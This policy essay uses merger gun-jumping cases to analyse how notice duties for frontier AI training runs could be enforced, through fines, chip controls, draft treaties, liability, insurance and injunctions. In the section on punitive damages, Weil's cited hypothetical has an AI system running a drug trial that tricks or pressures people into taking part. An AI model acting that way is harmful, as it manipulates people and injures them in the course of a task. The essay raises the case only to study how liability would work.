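In Europe, the telecoms group Altice signed a contract to buy PT Portugal in December 2014, notified the Commission in February 2015 and received clearance in April. The contract let Altice veto some of PT Portugal's ordinary business decisions, and Altice intervened in the business before clearance. In 2018 the Commission fined it €124.5 million, half for failing to notify before it took control and half for failing to wait for clearance. *EC imposes unprecedented fines on Illumina and Grail for gun jumping*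 (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2023) confirms that European law treats these as separate infringements. *EU Illumina-Grail Fine Cools Cos.' Merger Control Approach* (Cisnal de Ugarte and Fleischer, 2023) puts the fine at about 1 percent of Altice's global revenue, a tenth of the legal maximum.

In 2021 the EU's General Court took a tenth off the half of Altice's fine that was for failing to notify, because Altice had told the Commission about the deal before signing it. This lowered that half to about €56 million and saved Altice about €6 million, even though it had missed the formal duty. Such reductions give companies a small reason to talk to the regulator before they are ready to file. The Court of Justice reduced the same half again in 2023, to €52.9 million, which left a total fine of about €115 million.

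### A purchase kept just below the threshold

Unlike the oil companies and Altice, which told the authorities about their deals, Edwards Lifesciences, an American maker of heart devices, allegedly arranged a deal so that it wouldn't have to. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that Edwards set out to buy JC Medical while secretly negotiating to buy JenaValve. JC Medical and JenaValve were the only two companies running American clinical trials of a certain type of replacement heart valve, so a review of either purchase could have delayed both.

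The filing threshold at the time was $119.5 million, but JC Medical's owner, Genesis MedTech, thought the company was worth at least $125 million. Edwards paid $115 million, with further payments if JC Medical met certain milestones, and agreed to invest $25 million in Genesis. Edwards completed the purchase on 22 July 2024 without filing a notification or announcing the deal, and signed the agreement to buy JenaValve the next day. Edwards told JenaValve that the JC Medical deal was "below the threshold! Intentional".

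Under American law, if companies arrange a deal to avoid the duty to file, officials ignore the arrangement and look at the deal's substance. In July 2026 Edwards agreed to pay $10 million and Genesis $2 million, though both deny wrongdoing. The FTC calls the $12 million total the largest penalty ever for failing to file. The previous record, according to Weil's *Mind the Threshold*, was $11 million in 2016. The maximum fine, at $53,088 a day, had reached about $38 million for each company by the time the government sued, so together they agreed to pay about 16 percent of the maximum.

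The FTC learned of the alleged violation while investigating Edwards' planned purchase of JenaValve, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obtains record US$12 million penalty* (2026). A court blocked that purchase in January 2026. If Edwards had tried to buy only JC Medical, the FTC might never have looked at the JC Medical deal. Edwards must now notify the FTC before buying into certain other makers of such valves, but the announced terms do not require it to sell JC Medical.

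A developer could do the same by splitting its work into two models that each stay below the compute threshold, or by relying on the European exception for distilled models. A rule about substance would help prevent this, but officials would need evidence of the developer's purpose. The case against Edwards relies on emails and testimony that the FTC might not have had without another reason to investigate.

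### How Illumina weighed the fine

Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, went further than any of these companies by openly completing a purchase while it was under review. In September 2020 it announced that it would buy Grail, which was developing a blood test for early signs of cancer. The Commission opened an in-depth investigation on 22 July 2021, and on 18 August Illumina announced that it had completed the purchase.

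The Commission blocked the merger in September 2022, and in July 2023 it fined Illumina about €432 million for not waiting. According to the Commission's announcement, reproduced in Risk & Compliance's *Illumina and GRAIL fined for implementing their acquisition without prior merger control* (2023), Illumina had weighed the risk of a fine against the risk of a high break-up fee if it failed to buy Grail, and had considered the profits it might make by going ahead, even if it later had to give Grail up. The fine was 10 percent of turnover, the legal limit, even though the Commission treated Illumina's decision to keep Grail's business separate as a mitigating circumstance. The Commission fined Grail a symbolic €1,000.

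*European Commission Levies Record Fines on Illumina, GRAIL Merger* (Proffitt, 2023) reported that Illumina called the fine unlawful but said it had expected it and set money aside. Its directors may have prepared as well. Shareholders who later sued them allege that the board doubled the insurance protecting directors and officers from personal liability, from $150 million to $300 million, days before completing the purchase (Cohen Milstein, *Pavers and Road Builders Benefit Funds v. deSouza*, 2025).

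In the formula used earlier, the deterrent against silence is d × F, the chance of discovery times the fine. Illumina announced what it had done, so d was 1, and F turned out to be the largest fine the law allowed. It went ahead either because doing so was worth more to it than the fine or because it doubted that it would have to pay. It had good reason for doubt, because it had been challenging the Commission's jurisdiction in court since April 2021. If it thought it had an even chance of winning, the expected cost of a €432 million fine was only €216 million. Doubt about whether a duty applies therefore weakens a fine in the same way as a low chance of discovery.

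The fine was small compared with what Illumina lost on the purchase. Cohen Milstein's *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2024) alleges that Illumina had valued Grail at more than $8 billion and gave it up at a valuation of $2.74 billion, and it puts the damage to Illumina at more than $3.6 billion. That figure comes from shareholders suing for money, and Grail might have lost much of its value under any owner. But a company can estimate a fine capped at 10 percent of turnover far more easily than the cost of a failed merger.

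### How an uncertain trigger undid the fine

Illumina's purchase of Grail fell below the European merger threshold and every relevant national one because Grail had no turnover. The Commission thought turnover was a poor guide to Grail's importance. After receiving a complaint, it invited member states to refer the merger to it under Article 22 of the Merger Regulation. France did so, and five other countries joined its request. The Commission accepted the request in April 2021, seven months after Illumina announced the purchase.

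The General Court upheld this in July 2022, but the Court of Justice overturned its judgment on 3 September 2024. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024) explains that national authorities can't refer a merger they have no power to review under their own law. The judges stressed that thresholds give companies predictability and legal certainty, and that companies must be able to tell easily whether they have to notify a deal, and to whom.

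Without a valid referral, the Commission had never had jurisdiction. Three days after the ruling, it withdrew six decisions, including the one imposing the fine (European Commission, *Commission decision withdrawing decisions in cases M.10188*, 2024). The judges had found that the duty to wait didn't apply, not that the fine was too large or that Illumina was right to go ahead early. Illumina (2024) announced that the €432 million was no longer payable. By then it had spun Grail off as a separate company, in June 2024, after American regulators had also fought the merger.

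The Commission stretched its powers because a company with no sales can still matter greatly to competition. AI poses a similar problem, since a model trained with relatively little computation can be dangerous. The AI Act deals with this by letting the Commission designate models below 10^25 FLOP if their capabilities are high enough. Because legislators wrote that power into the Act, the Illumina ruling doesn't directly threaten it. The exclusion for research is more open to challenge. A developer fined heavily over a model it had kept for internal use could argue, as Illumina did, that the duty never applied to it.

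### Daily fines and the length of a training run

A daily fine for failing to notify seems well suited to training runs, since the developer pays more the longer the regulator remains uninformed. How well it works depends on when the violation ends. The oil companies' violation ended when they gave EP back its independence, whereas Edwards' alleged violation was continuing two years after it bought JC Medical because it had never filed.

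The table applies the maximum American daily fine to an unreported training run of 10^25 FLOP on the A100 chips described at the start, with the chips working at a third of full speed.

| When the violation ends | Days counted | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| When a run on 100,000 chips finishes | 11 | $0.6 million |
| When a run on 10,000 chips finishes | 112 | $5.9 million |
| When officials discover it after two years | 730 | $38.8 million |

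If the daily fine stops accruing when the run ends, a developer with more chips pays less for the same training because it finishes sooner, even though officials have had less time to notice the run. Counting the days until the developer files removes this advantage. Even then, the fine would take 565 days to cancel out the $30 million that the developer in the earlier example gains by staying silent, assuming discovery is certain.

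A waiting period also gives developers more reason not to give notice. Leaving 10,000 chips idle for 30 days would cost between $11 million and $22 million at the rental prices used earlier. The oil companies' review took eight months, and a wait that long would cost $87 million to $174 million. So a law that adds a waiting period to a notice duty needs a larger penalty than one that requires notice alone.

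### Hiding and undoing a training run

An unreported merger is easier for officials to detect than an unreported training run would be. A merger needs a buyer and a seller, and in the United States both must file. Shareholders receive money, and customers deal with a new company. Even so, Edwards bought JC Medical without the FTC knowing at the time. A developer can train a model on its own chips with no counterparty. Outsiders may see that a data centre is drawing a gigawatt of power, but they can't tell from this whether it is training one very large model or answering millions of customers' questions.

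A merger is also easier to reverse. The FTC approved the oil deal only after the companies agreed to sell EP's Utah business to another operator, and Grail's shares began trading separately the day after Illumina spun it off. Reversal has limits, though, because the sale could not erase what XCL's and Verdun's employees had already learned from seeing EP's customer contracts and prices.

Most of the problem with a training run is of this kind. A regulator could order a developer to delete a model's parameters, but the researchers would still know which methods had worked, other models might already have learned from its outputs, and a thief might have a copy. A wait before training is therefore more valuable than a wait before a merger, and a penalty afterwards is a poorer substitute for it. However, a very large run usually takes weeks, while Illumina and Edwards each completed their purchases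 in a day. Officials who learn of a run late may therefore still be able to stop it before the model is finished.

The power to break up a merger probably also makes companies more willing to file, since a buyer that goes ahead early may lose what it has paid for. But the Commission ordered Illumina to sell Grail because it expected the merger to harm competition, not because Illumina had broken the waiting rule. For that breach, it fined Illumina and temporarily ordered the companies to keep Grail separate and prepare for a possible sale. Argentina's demand for demolition similarly failed because the court found no unlawful pollution. A developer that wants to sell its model in Europe faces a risk comparable to the buyer's, because the Commission can order the model off the market, but a developer that wants the model only for its own research has no European sales to lose.

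## A draft treaty that requires notice and approval of training

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would give officials far more power over training runs than American officials have over mergers, which they must persuade a court to stop. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that AI much smarter than people would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like today's methods. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would ban the largest runs worldwide and require an international agency's permission for much smaller ones. The drafters write that they aren't well versed in international law and that many of their numbers are guesses.

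### What the training article requires

Article IV bans every training run above 10^24 FLOP. It also bans runs above 10^23 FLOP that further train an existing model, including models that predate the treaty. Governments must report every run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to a new International Superintelligence Agency before it starts. Developers may carry out runs below 10^22 FLOP without telling the agency.

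These limits are very low. The ban starts at a tenth of the European notice threshold, and Grok 4 used about 500 times as much computation as the ban would allow. At the rental prices used earlier, a run at the reporting level would cost $12,000 to $56,000, so some university laboratories would have to file.

The draft treaty requires far more information than a European notice does. The report must contain all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. The agency's staff may also examine all the training data under supervision, with a log of their access and safeguards against copying. If they don't get enough access, the agency can refuse the run. The agency also approves in advance a set of small changes that the developer may make during training.

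If the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, the training run is approved automatically. But the agency can extend this period by giving notice that it needs more time, and the treaty doesn't limit the number of extensions. A government can appeal against excessive delay only to the agency's own director or its Executive Council. So although the rule is formally a waiting period, the agency can make it a requirement of approval by repeatedly extending the period instead of issuing a refusal.

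Once training begins, the agency may monitor the run and ask for the finished model and checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. If it sees worrying abilities or behaviour, it can pause that run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe.

A government that discovers an unapproved run must report and halt it, and the run can resume only with the agency's approval. Article IV sets no fine for the developer, so each government would have to decide how to punish a developer that failed to give notice. Governments face much harsher consequences. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, other members may use cyberattacks or military force against facilities where there is credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence.

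The treaty presumes such an attempt when development is unauthorised and breaks the limits in Article IV. Read literally, this might cover an undeclared run that cost $12,000. Force must also be necessary and proportionate, so an attack over such a small run would itself breach the treaty. But the draft provides few options between a halt and measures against a whole country.

### From silence as consent to written approval

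Two months after the book came out, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a longer version of the draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) keeps the three thresholds but drops the 30-day rule. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the training site, approve the run in writing, and check that it uses only techniques on an approved list.

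The change matters most if the authority is slow or short of staff. An overworked agency that failed to ask for more time under the 30-day rule would let a dangerous run go ahead, while under the later version it would delay harmless ones. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips could finish a 10^22 FLOP run in about a week, so a developer could easily spend longer waiting for the inspectors than training the model. Each of the two rivals can also veto the other's runs, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps this double approval.

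### Chips as a reason to comply

Belfield also wants notice requirements to develop into approval requirements, but he would enforce them mainly by controlling who can buy advanced chips. Each country would regulate its own developers, and an international agency would check whether each country's rules met a common standard. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to a country that failed the check. He takes the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that don't accept international safeguards. Each government could similarly stop domestic developers that evaded the rules from accumulating chips.

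| | Book's draft treaty | Scher and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that need permission | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Above about 10^26 FLOP, in a later phase |
| Runs banned because of their size | Above 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP | None |
| If the authority doesn't answer | Run may start after 30 days | Run may not start | Not settled |
| Who gives permission | International agency | American and Chinese inspectors | National regulator |
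| What a country outside the system loses | AI chips and the machines that make them | AI chips and the machines that make them | The most advanced AI chips |

A threat to withhold chips avoids most of the problems that make damages between states a weak incentive. Argentina waited almost four years for a court's declaration, but an exporting country can stop shipments without going to court, before anyone has suffered harm, and without showing what a timely notice would have changed. Countries with greater ambitions in AI would also lose more. Because all of a country's developers would lose access to chips, its government would have good reason to find any developer that failed to give notice.

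Belfield explains why the threat might last. New chips make old ones uncompetitive within a few years or even months, so a country can't rely on a stockpile. Many steps in the supply chain depend on a single company, and the main producers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. By contrast, each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

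One weakness of any embargo is that each exporter would prefer the others to give up their sales. To address this, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying countries and having members refuse imports made with AI from uncertified ones. Enforcing these trade limits could be a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading with uncertified countries would risk its own access to the market.

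The loss also has to match what a developer gains by staying silent. Suppose the developer in the earlier example would lose $5 billion if it could no longer buy new chips. Under Belfield's rules, it could give notice, obtain approval and carry out its run, so silence would save it the $50 million cost of notice. Leaving damages aside, a 1 percent chance of discovery would be enough to make notice cheaper. The draft treaty would make the same run illegal, so complying would mean giving up the $1 billion the run is worth to the developer, and the chance of discovery would have to be above 20 percent to deter it. A ban therefore needs much better detection than a notice duty backed by the same loss.

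The threat is weakest against the two countries that matter most. The United States could lose its supply only if its allies turned against it. China had already lost access to the most advanced chips when Belfield wrote, so his agreement would reward China by offering a way to regain them. Belfield expected the American export controls to continue, but by December 2026 the podcast host Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, was calling on Congress to restore and strengthen them. Wiblin thinks this would improve the American position in any treaty talks with China. Belfield also concedes that an embargo encourages smuggling and domestic chip-making, and that countries such as the United Arab Emirates may resent a system in which others decide what they can buy.

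### How an unreported run could come to light

Inspectors would start with the chips. Under the draft treaty, members must register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Belfield thinks a useful registry could begin with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and the largest cloud providers. Cloud providers could report very large jobs as well as the size of their data centres.

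A large site's power demand shows that it exists but not what it is being used for. The draft treaty therefore allows inspectors, cameras and power measurements inside registered sites, and the agency can rerun a declared job to check that the declaration was true.

The draft treaty would protect insiders more strongly than the American whistleblower laws do. It covers contractors and suppliers as well as employees, cancels confidentiality agreements that would stop them from reporting, and requires members to offer them asylum. If a report is credible, a majority of the Executive Council can order an inspection, and the country must open the site within 24 hours. Each country faces at most 20 such inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit.

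Nobody knows how often these efforts would succeed. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find a data centre with around 10,000 H100s, but they are much less sure about smaller ones. The search also depends partly on each government's willingness to look, and a government running the secret project itself would have little reason to. Training spread over many sites would be harder to spot because no single building would need to stand out. Chips that can show their location or activity would help, but versions able to withstand a determined government may take two to five years to develop.

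Detection would also get harder over time. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the computation needed for a given ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that pace, in a little over four years, a run at the reporting threshold would produce a model as capable as one from a run banned today. Both versions of the treaty therefore restrict research into better training methods as well as training itself.

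### Objections and the drafters' replies

Companies and governments would have to reveal a great deal. The book's draft keeps reports secret unless the agency finds a violation, but in the later version the coalition's technical staff share information about declared runs with the United States and China. An American company would have to let a Chinese inspector check its code. Scher and colleagues would forbid inspectors from taking data off site, but they admit that secrets may leak and that the United States would give up its lead. Industry has resisted weaker measures. In the 1990s, Belfield recalls, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared exposing their trade secrets. Trager and colleagues would reduce the problem by having only national regulators deal with companies, though other countries would then have to trust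 those regulators.

The arrangement also concentrates power. In the book's draft, the Executive Council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the agency's director can change the thresholds immediately for up to 30 days. In the later version, the council initially has only two members, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a private company may build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. That reply is strong for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who doubts that it is close would be accepting a powerful new authority to avoid a danger that may never arise.

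The treaty would also hold back useful research. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the threshold for the proposed ban. The treaty would let people keep using existing models and would allow exceptions for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify it. Their argument depends on the risk being roughly that large and on the treaty greatly reducing it. A government that agrees that the risk is that large but doubts that the treaty would greatly reduce it might reasonably prefer Belfield's plan, which lets the largest runs continue under supervision.

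### What governments said in 2026

The American government has rejected international control of AI in general. On 23 September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science policy, told the UN Security Council that a prosperous future "will not be secured by a global regulator" (MeriTalk, *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*). He argued that each country should make its own rules. At the same meeting the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for international cooperation (Anews, *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'*, 2026). The administration is open to some joint action, though, and in June a senior State Department official said it was talking to allies about coordinated responses to certain security threats (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*, 2026).

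China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Such a framework is closer to the book's draft treaty, which gives seats to the permanent members of the Security Council, than to a council of two. But Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety even after progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

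Some legislators want to go further than their governments. In Britain, a bill from the MP Alex Sobel would ban superintelligence, restrict the resources needed to build it and commit the country to seeking an international ban. More than 70 members of Parliament asked the prime minister to support the bill, but the government called it the wrong approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a similar ban, along with a pause on AI development until the country has safety rules (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives.

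MIRI doesn't claim that governments are ready for the treaty. It argues that political will often looks absent until a crisis or near miss suddenly creates it, and it proposes building up to the treaty in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking chips at home. They would then tell each other about major training runs before the runs start, perhaps years before either country accepted a limit on them. This asks much less than the full treaty, but the United States couldn't reliably do it today because federal law doesn't require developers to notify the government of training runs in advance.

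## Ways to make giving notice the better choice

If Congress required notice of training runs, it would also have to make complying worthwhile for developers. In the example used so far, notice costs the developer $50 million and saves it $20 million in expected damages, so silence leaves it $30 million better off. Lawmakers can make silence more expensive or notice less expensive. Both approaches cost someone money, and some methods could make developers more secretive than they are now.

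### Fines and the cost of filing

A fine outweighs the gain from silence if the fine multiplied by the chance of discovery exceeds $30 million. If officials discover 30 percent of developers who don't give notice, the fine must exceed $100 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million would then add only $300,000 to the expected cost of silence.

The table shows how large the fine must be as the cost of notice and the chance of discovery change.

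| Cost of giving notice | 10 percent discovered | 30 percent discovered | 60 percent discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million | No fine needed | No fine needed | No fine needed |
| $50 million | $300 million | $100 million | $50 million |
| $200 million | $1.8 billion | $600 million | $300 million |

The $200 million row assumes that the law adds a longer waiting period, so the fine has to be six times as large. The longer wait is also hard to justify in the example, because notice would then cost $200 million, as much as the expected harm it prevents. The longer wait makes sense only if officials would use the extra time to prevent more harm.

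In the $15 million row, the regulator keeps the notice secret and the run starts on schedule. Giving notice then costs the developer less than it saves, so the developer gives notice even without the threat of a fine. But the regulator has to guard its files as carefully as the developer guards its own, and the public gets no warning.

The developer's saving also depends on somebody reading the notice. If nobody does, the risk stays the same, the $20 million saving disappears, and even a filing that costs $15 million isn't worth making. With a 30 percent chance of discovery, the law would then need a $50 million fine to make developers file, and the unread notices would do no good. Notices could easily go unread as more runs cross the threshold each year and most of the notices look alike. A regulator could ask for a single page at first and demand details only when something stands out,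 such as a run ten times larger than the developer's last.

Better detection allows a smaller fine to deter violations equally well. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes licensing frontier models much as American officials certify aircraft, counts unapproved use of a model within the company that developed it among the main problems. It recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers and research on tracking computing use. Cloud companies and taxpayers would pay for much of this. A huge fine is a poor substitute for detection because a start-up that has spent its investors' money on chips may be unable to pay it.

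### Strict liability and its critics

Legislators could instead make developers pay for more of the harm they cause. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) argues that this directly addresses the basic problem that developers impose risks on other people without bearing them. He would hold developers strictly liable. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares training a frontier model to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities for which American law holds people liable for the resulting harm however careful they are.

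He thinks negligence law is too narrow. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk. He expects courts likewise to ask whether an AI developer followed standard safety practice, not whether it should have trained the model at all.

The example already assumes strict liability, under which giving notice saves the developer $20 million. Under a negligence rule, it would save nothing if victims couldn't prove that the failure to give notice caused the harm. The $20 million isn't enough to make the developer file, but with a 30 percent chance of discovery, it reduces the fine needed from $167 million to $100 million.

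Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability would hold back innovation. Weil replies that it would, if properly applied, discourage only projects whose risks exceed their expected benefits. If a project benefits people who don't pay for it, he thinks governments should subsidise it openly instead of letting its developer impose risks for free.

Other critics find it unfair to hold a developer liable when it took every known precaution, since nobody can yet guarantee how a model will behave. They note that American courts have managed to judge complicated engineering evidence about products such as chainsaws. They would keep fault as the test but make the developer prove that it wasn't at fault, much as airlines must after an accident. Weil answers that known precautions may not be good enough, and that a developer that owes nothing once it has taken them has little reason to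 look for better ones or to wait until somebody finds them.

For advance notice, however, the critics' rule could work better than Weil's. A developer that ignored a notice law would struggle to prove that it had been careful. If it also had to prove that its failure to give notice made no difference, its expected damages would exceed the cost of filing. The drawback is that victims of careful developers would get no compensation.

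Another objection is that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that this would happen if it raised their cost of insuring against injury by more than the added safety is worth to them. That depends on how much safer developers would become, which nobody has measured.

### Punitive damages after near misses

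Punitive damages don't increase what a company pays once a disaster has bankrupted it. In the example, paying for $100 billion of harm already takes all of the developer's $20 billion, so the developer would pay no more if a jury added $200 billion in punitive damages.

Weil would therefore award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug and tricks or pressures people into taking part. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The court finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. To make the company pay for that risk as well as the injuries, the court would award each participant $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

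The same idea applies to the developer in the example. It couldn't pay for $80 billion of the disaster, and a 1 percent chance of this is an expected cost of $800 million. If near misses are ten times as common as disasters, courts can recover that sum by charging $8 billion for each near miss. The table assumes that victims of a near miss also have a 50 percent chance of making the developer pay, and that notice makes near misses a fifth less likely, as it does disasters.

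| Near misses for each disaster | Punitive damages needed for each | What the developer can pay | Total saving from notice | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $8 billion | $8 billion | $100 million | Notice |
| 2 | $40 billion | $20 billion | $60 million | Notice |
| 1 | $80 billion | $20 billion | $40 million | Silence |

The proposal thus depends, as Weil accepts, on how often a dangerous model causes a near miss before it causes a catastrophe. He calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with only ten, they probably won't deter the most extreme risks. Ten near misses are enough in the example because the harm is only five times what the developer can pay.

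A developer might also prevent the near misses without reducing the larger danger. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil says he would set higher punitive damages where the measures that prevent the small accident would also reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

American law is a serious obstacle. Courts normally allow punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and constitutional due process limits how far the award can exceed the victim's loss. In the clinical trial example, the award is 200 times the loss. Weil thinks state courts could relax the recklessness requirement and that legislatures could do so sooner. If a developer deliberately broke a notice law, the existing requirement might be easier to meet, since the developer's silence would be some evidence of recklessness.

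In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) doubts that the method would work even if courts allowed it. Accidents that reveal a larger danger may be hard to find, and juries' estimates of what might have happened would vary widely. Companies might conclude that good lawyers are a safer investment than safety research. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk rests on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. In the interview he adds that juries can be imprecise as long as they aren't biased in one direction, because a developer responds to what it expects to pay on average.

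That is a fair reply about average awards, but the prospect of paying billions would make developers even more reluctant to describe dangers in a notice. A legislature could forbid plaintiffs to use the notice itself as evidence but let them prove the same facts from other records. This would preserve developers' incentive to file, but it would hurt victims who have no other records to use.

### Compulsory insurance

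Insurance increases what victims can collect. If the developer had to carry $40 billion of coverage on top of its own $20 billion, victims could collect $60 billion. Notice would then reduce expected damages by $60 million, which is more than giving notice costs.

Only $20 million of that reduction comes from the developer's own assets. The other $40 million goes to the insurer, so the developer benefits from it only if the insurer charges less for a run with notice. A premium that just covered expected losses would be $200 million without notice and $160 million with it. If the insurer charged the same either way, the developer would have the same incentives as before and would not give notice. It would give notice if the discount were more than $30 million.

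Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that insurers have good reason to vary their prices with risk, because they lose money if they misjudge it. He expects them to look at a model's training computation, safety tests and planned uses, and to charge more when they can't tell how dangerous it is, so secretive developers would pay higher premiums. Policies would normally run for a year and cover the whole company, but the insurer would have to reassess the risk when the developer undertook a new frontier training run. The developer would therefore have to tell its insurer about the run, and the law could require the insurer to tell the regulator.

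Weil argues that insurers can price a catastrophe that has never happened, which critics doubt. He points out that they covered satellite launches before they had any record of losses, and nuclear reactors before one had melted down. Insurers need a price at which they are willing to offer coverage, not an exact probability. He concedes that this doesn't work for the very largest disasters, where the insurer would go bankrupt too.

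The insurance market may also be too small. Weil said in the 2024 interview that policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025), one company can combine several policies to get at most $20 billion of coverage. Together with the developer's own $20 billion, this would make notice worth $40 million, which is $10 million too little. A fine of about $33 million would make up the difference if failures to give notice were discovered 30 percent of the time.

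More cover might come from an arrangement like the one for nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, insurers pay roughly the first $500 million after an American reactor accident, the nuclear industry jointly pays about the next $13 billion, and the government takes on the rest, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). The paper suggests that a government offering such a guarantee to AI developers could demand transparency in return. Notice of training runs would be an obvious condition, though taxpayers would bear the risk. Weil likes the idea of sharing losses across the industry, because each developer would then have a stake in how careful its rivals are. Each would also have a reason to report a rival's secret run.

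Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks that whether compulsory insurance improves safety depends on the details. He would limit it to catastrophes, which ordinary policies mostly exclude, and encourage developers to form a specialised insurer they jointly own. He would ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because the company would still mostly be covering its losses with its own money. He thinks the biggest technology companies could pay $20 billion themselves, and he expects compulsory insurance to have more effect on smaller developers, among which he counted Anthropic, then valued at about $60 billion.

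The nuclear industry also offers an encouraging example of an insurer's partner sharing its findings. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes a mutual insurer whose members must join an industry body that inspects their plants. When one utility ignored the inspectors' warnings, the body took the warnings to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

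Critics cited in Trout's 2025 article have found that some insurers encouraged clients to comply only superficially or hide information to avoid liability. An AI insurer that expected a notice to help plaintiffs might likewise advise its client to write as little as possible. A developer could also hide a run from its insurer. If the insurer then refused to pay, victims could go uncompensated. The law could require the insurer to pay them first and then recover the money from the developer.

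Private insurance won't cover every risk, so Trout proposed in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the government insure AI developers and charge a fee for each large training run. The government would set the fee by surveying experts, whose pay would be designed to reward honest estimates. The fee might make developers more careful, but it would also make hiding a run more profitable. In the example, a $100 million fee would raise the cost of declaring the run to $150 million. With a 30 percent chance of discovery, the fine needed to deter hiding it would rise to about $433 million.

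### Orders to stop a run

Damages and fines let a developer proceed without giving notice if it pays. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) call this kind of protection a liability rule. They contrast it with a property rule, under which nobody may take what is yours unless you agree to a price. A liability rule protects a factory's neighbours if the factory has to pay them for its smoke, and a property rule protects them if a court closes the factory until they consent.

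Truth on the Market's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* summarises the usual advice, which is to require consent where the harm is hard to value but bargaining is easy, and payment where the harm is easier to value but bargaining is hard. A training run fits neither case, because nobody can value the danger beforehand and a developer can't negotiate with everyone its model might hurt. But a regulator can act for all of those people. If a court stops a run until the developer has filed notice, the developer can't simply pay to override their right to know.

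The cost of an order to stop training depends on how many chips it idles. If officials discover 30 percent of unreported runs, the order has to cost the developer more than $100 million, as the fine did. At the rental prices used earlier, stopping 100,000 chips for 30 days would idle computing worth $108 million to $216 million. With 10,000 chips, the order would have to last between four and a half and nine months. If a court lifted the order as soon as the developer filed notice, the order would deter almost no one.

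A developer with enough chips could also finish a run before most courts could issue the order, so a useful law would let the court forbid the developer to use or sell the finished model until officials had reviewed it. The law would also have to make notice a condition of starting a run, to avoid the result in the pulp mills case, where Uruguay could lawfully have built the same mill after giving notice.

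If a judge mistakenly stopped a run that was below the threshold, the developer could not recover the lost weeks, and its customers would have to wait too. Competitors would be tempted to seek such orders if the law let them, so it would be safer to let only the regulator request them.

### Presuming that an unreported run caused the harm

A law could presume that a model from an unreported run caused the harm unless its developer proves otherwise. This would help victims prove causation, which is where many cases fail. In the example, victims who identify the developer win or settle 70 percent of their cases. If the presumption raised this to a little over 90 percent, failing to give notice would cost the developer more than giving it.

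The presumption doesn't help victims who never identify a developer, and they are least likely to identify one whose run was secret. It might also make the wrong company pay. If criminals attacked a hospital with one company's model, another company that had missed a filing deadline could be liable because it couldn't prove its innocence. To prevent this, the law could apply the presumption only after the victim showed that the attackers had access to the unreported model and that it was capable of the attack.

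A developer with good logs could then clear itself, so the presumption would give developers a reason to keep the kind of records Kierans and colleagues recommend.

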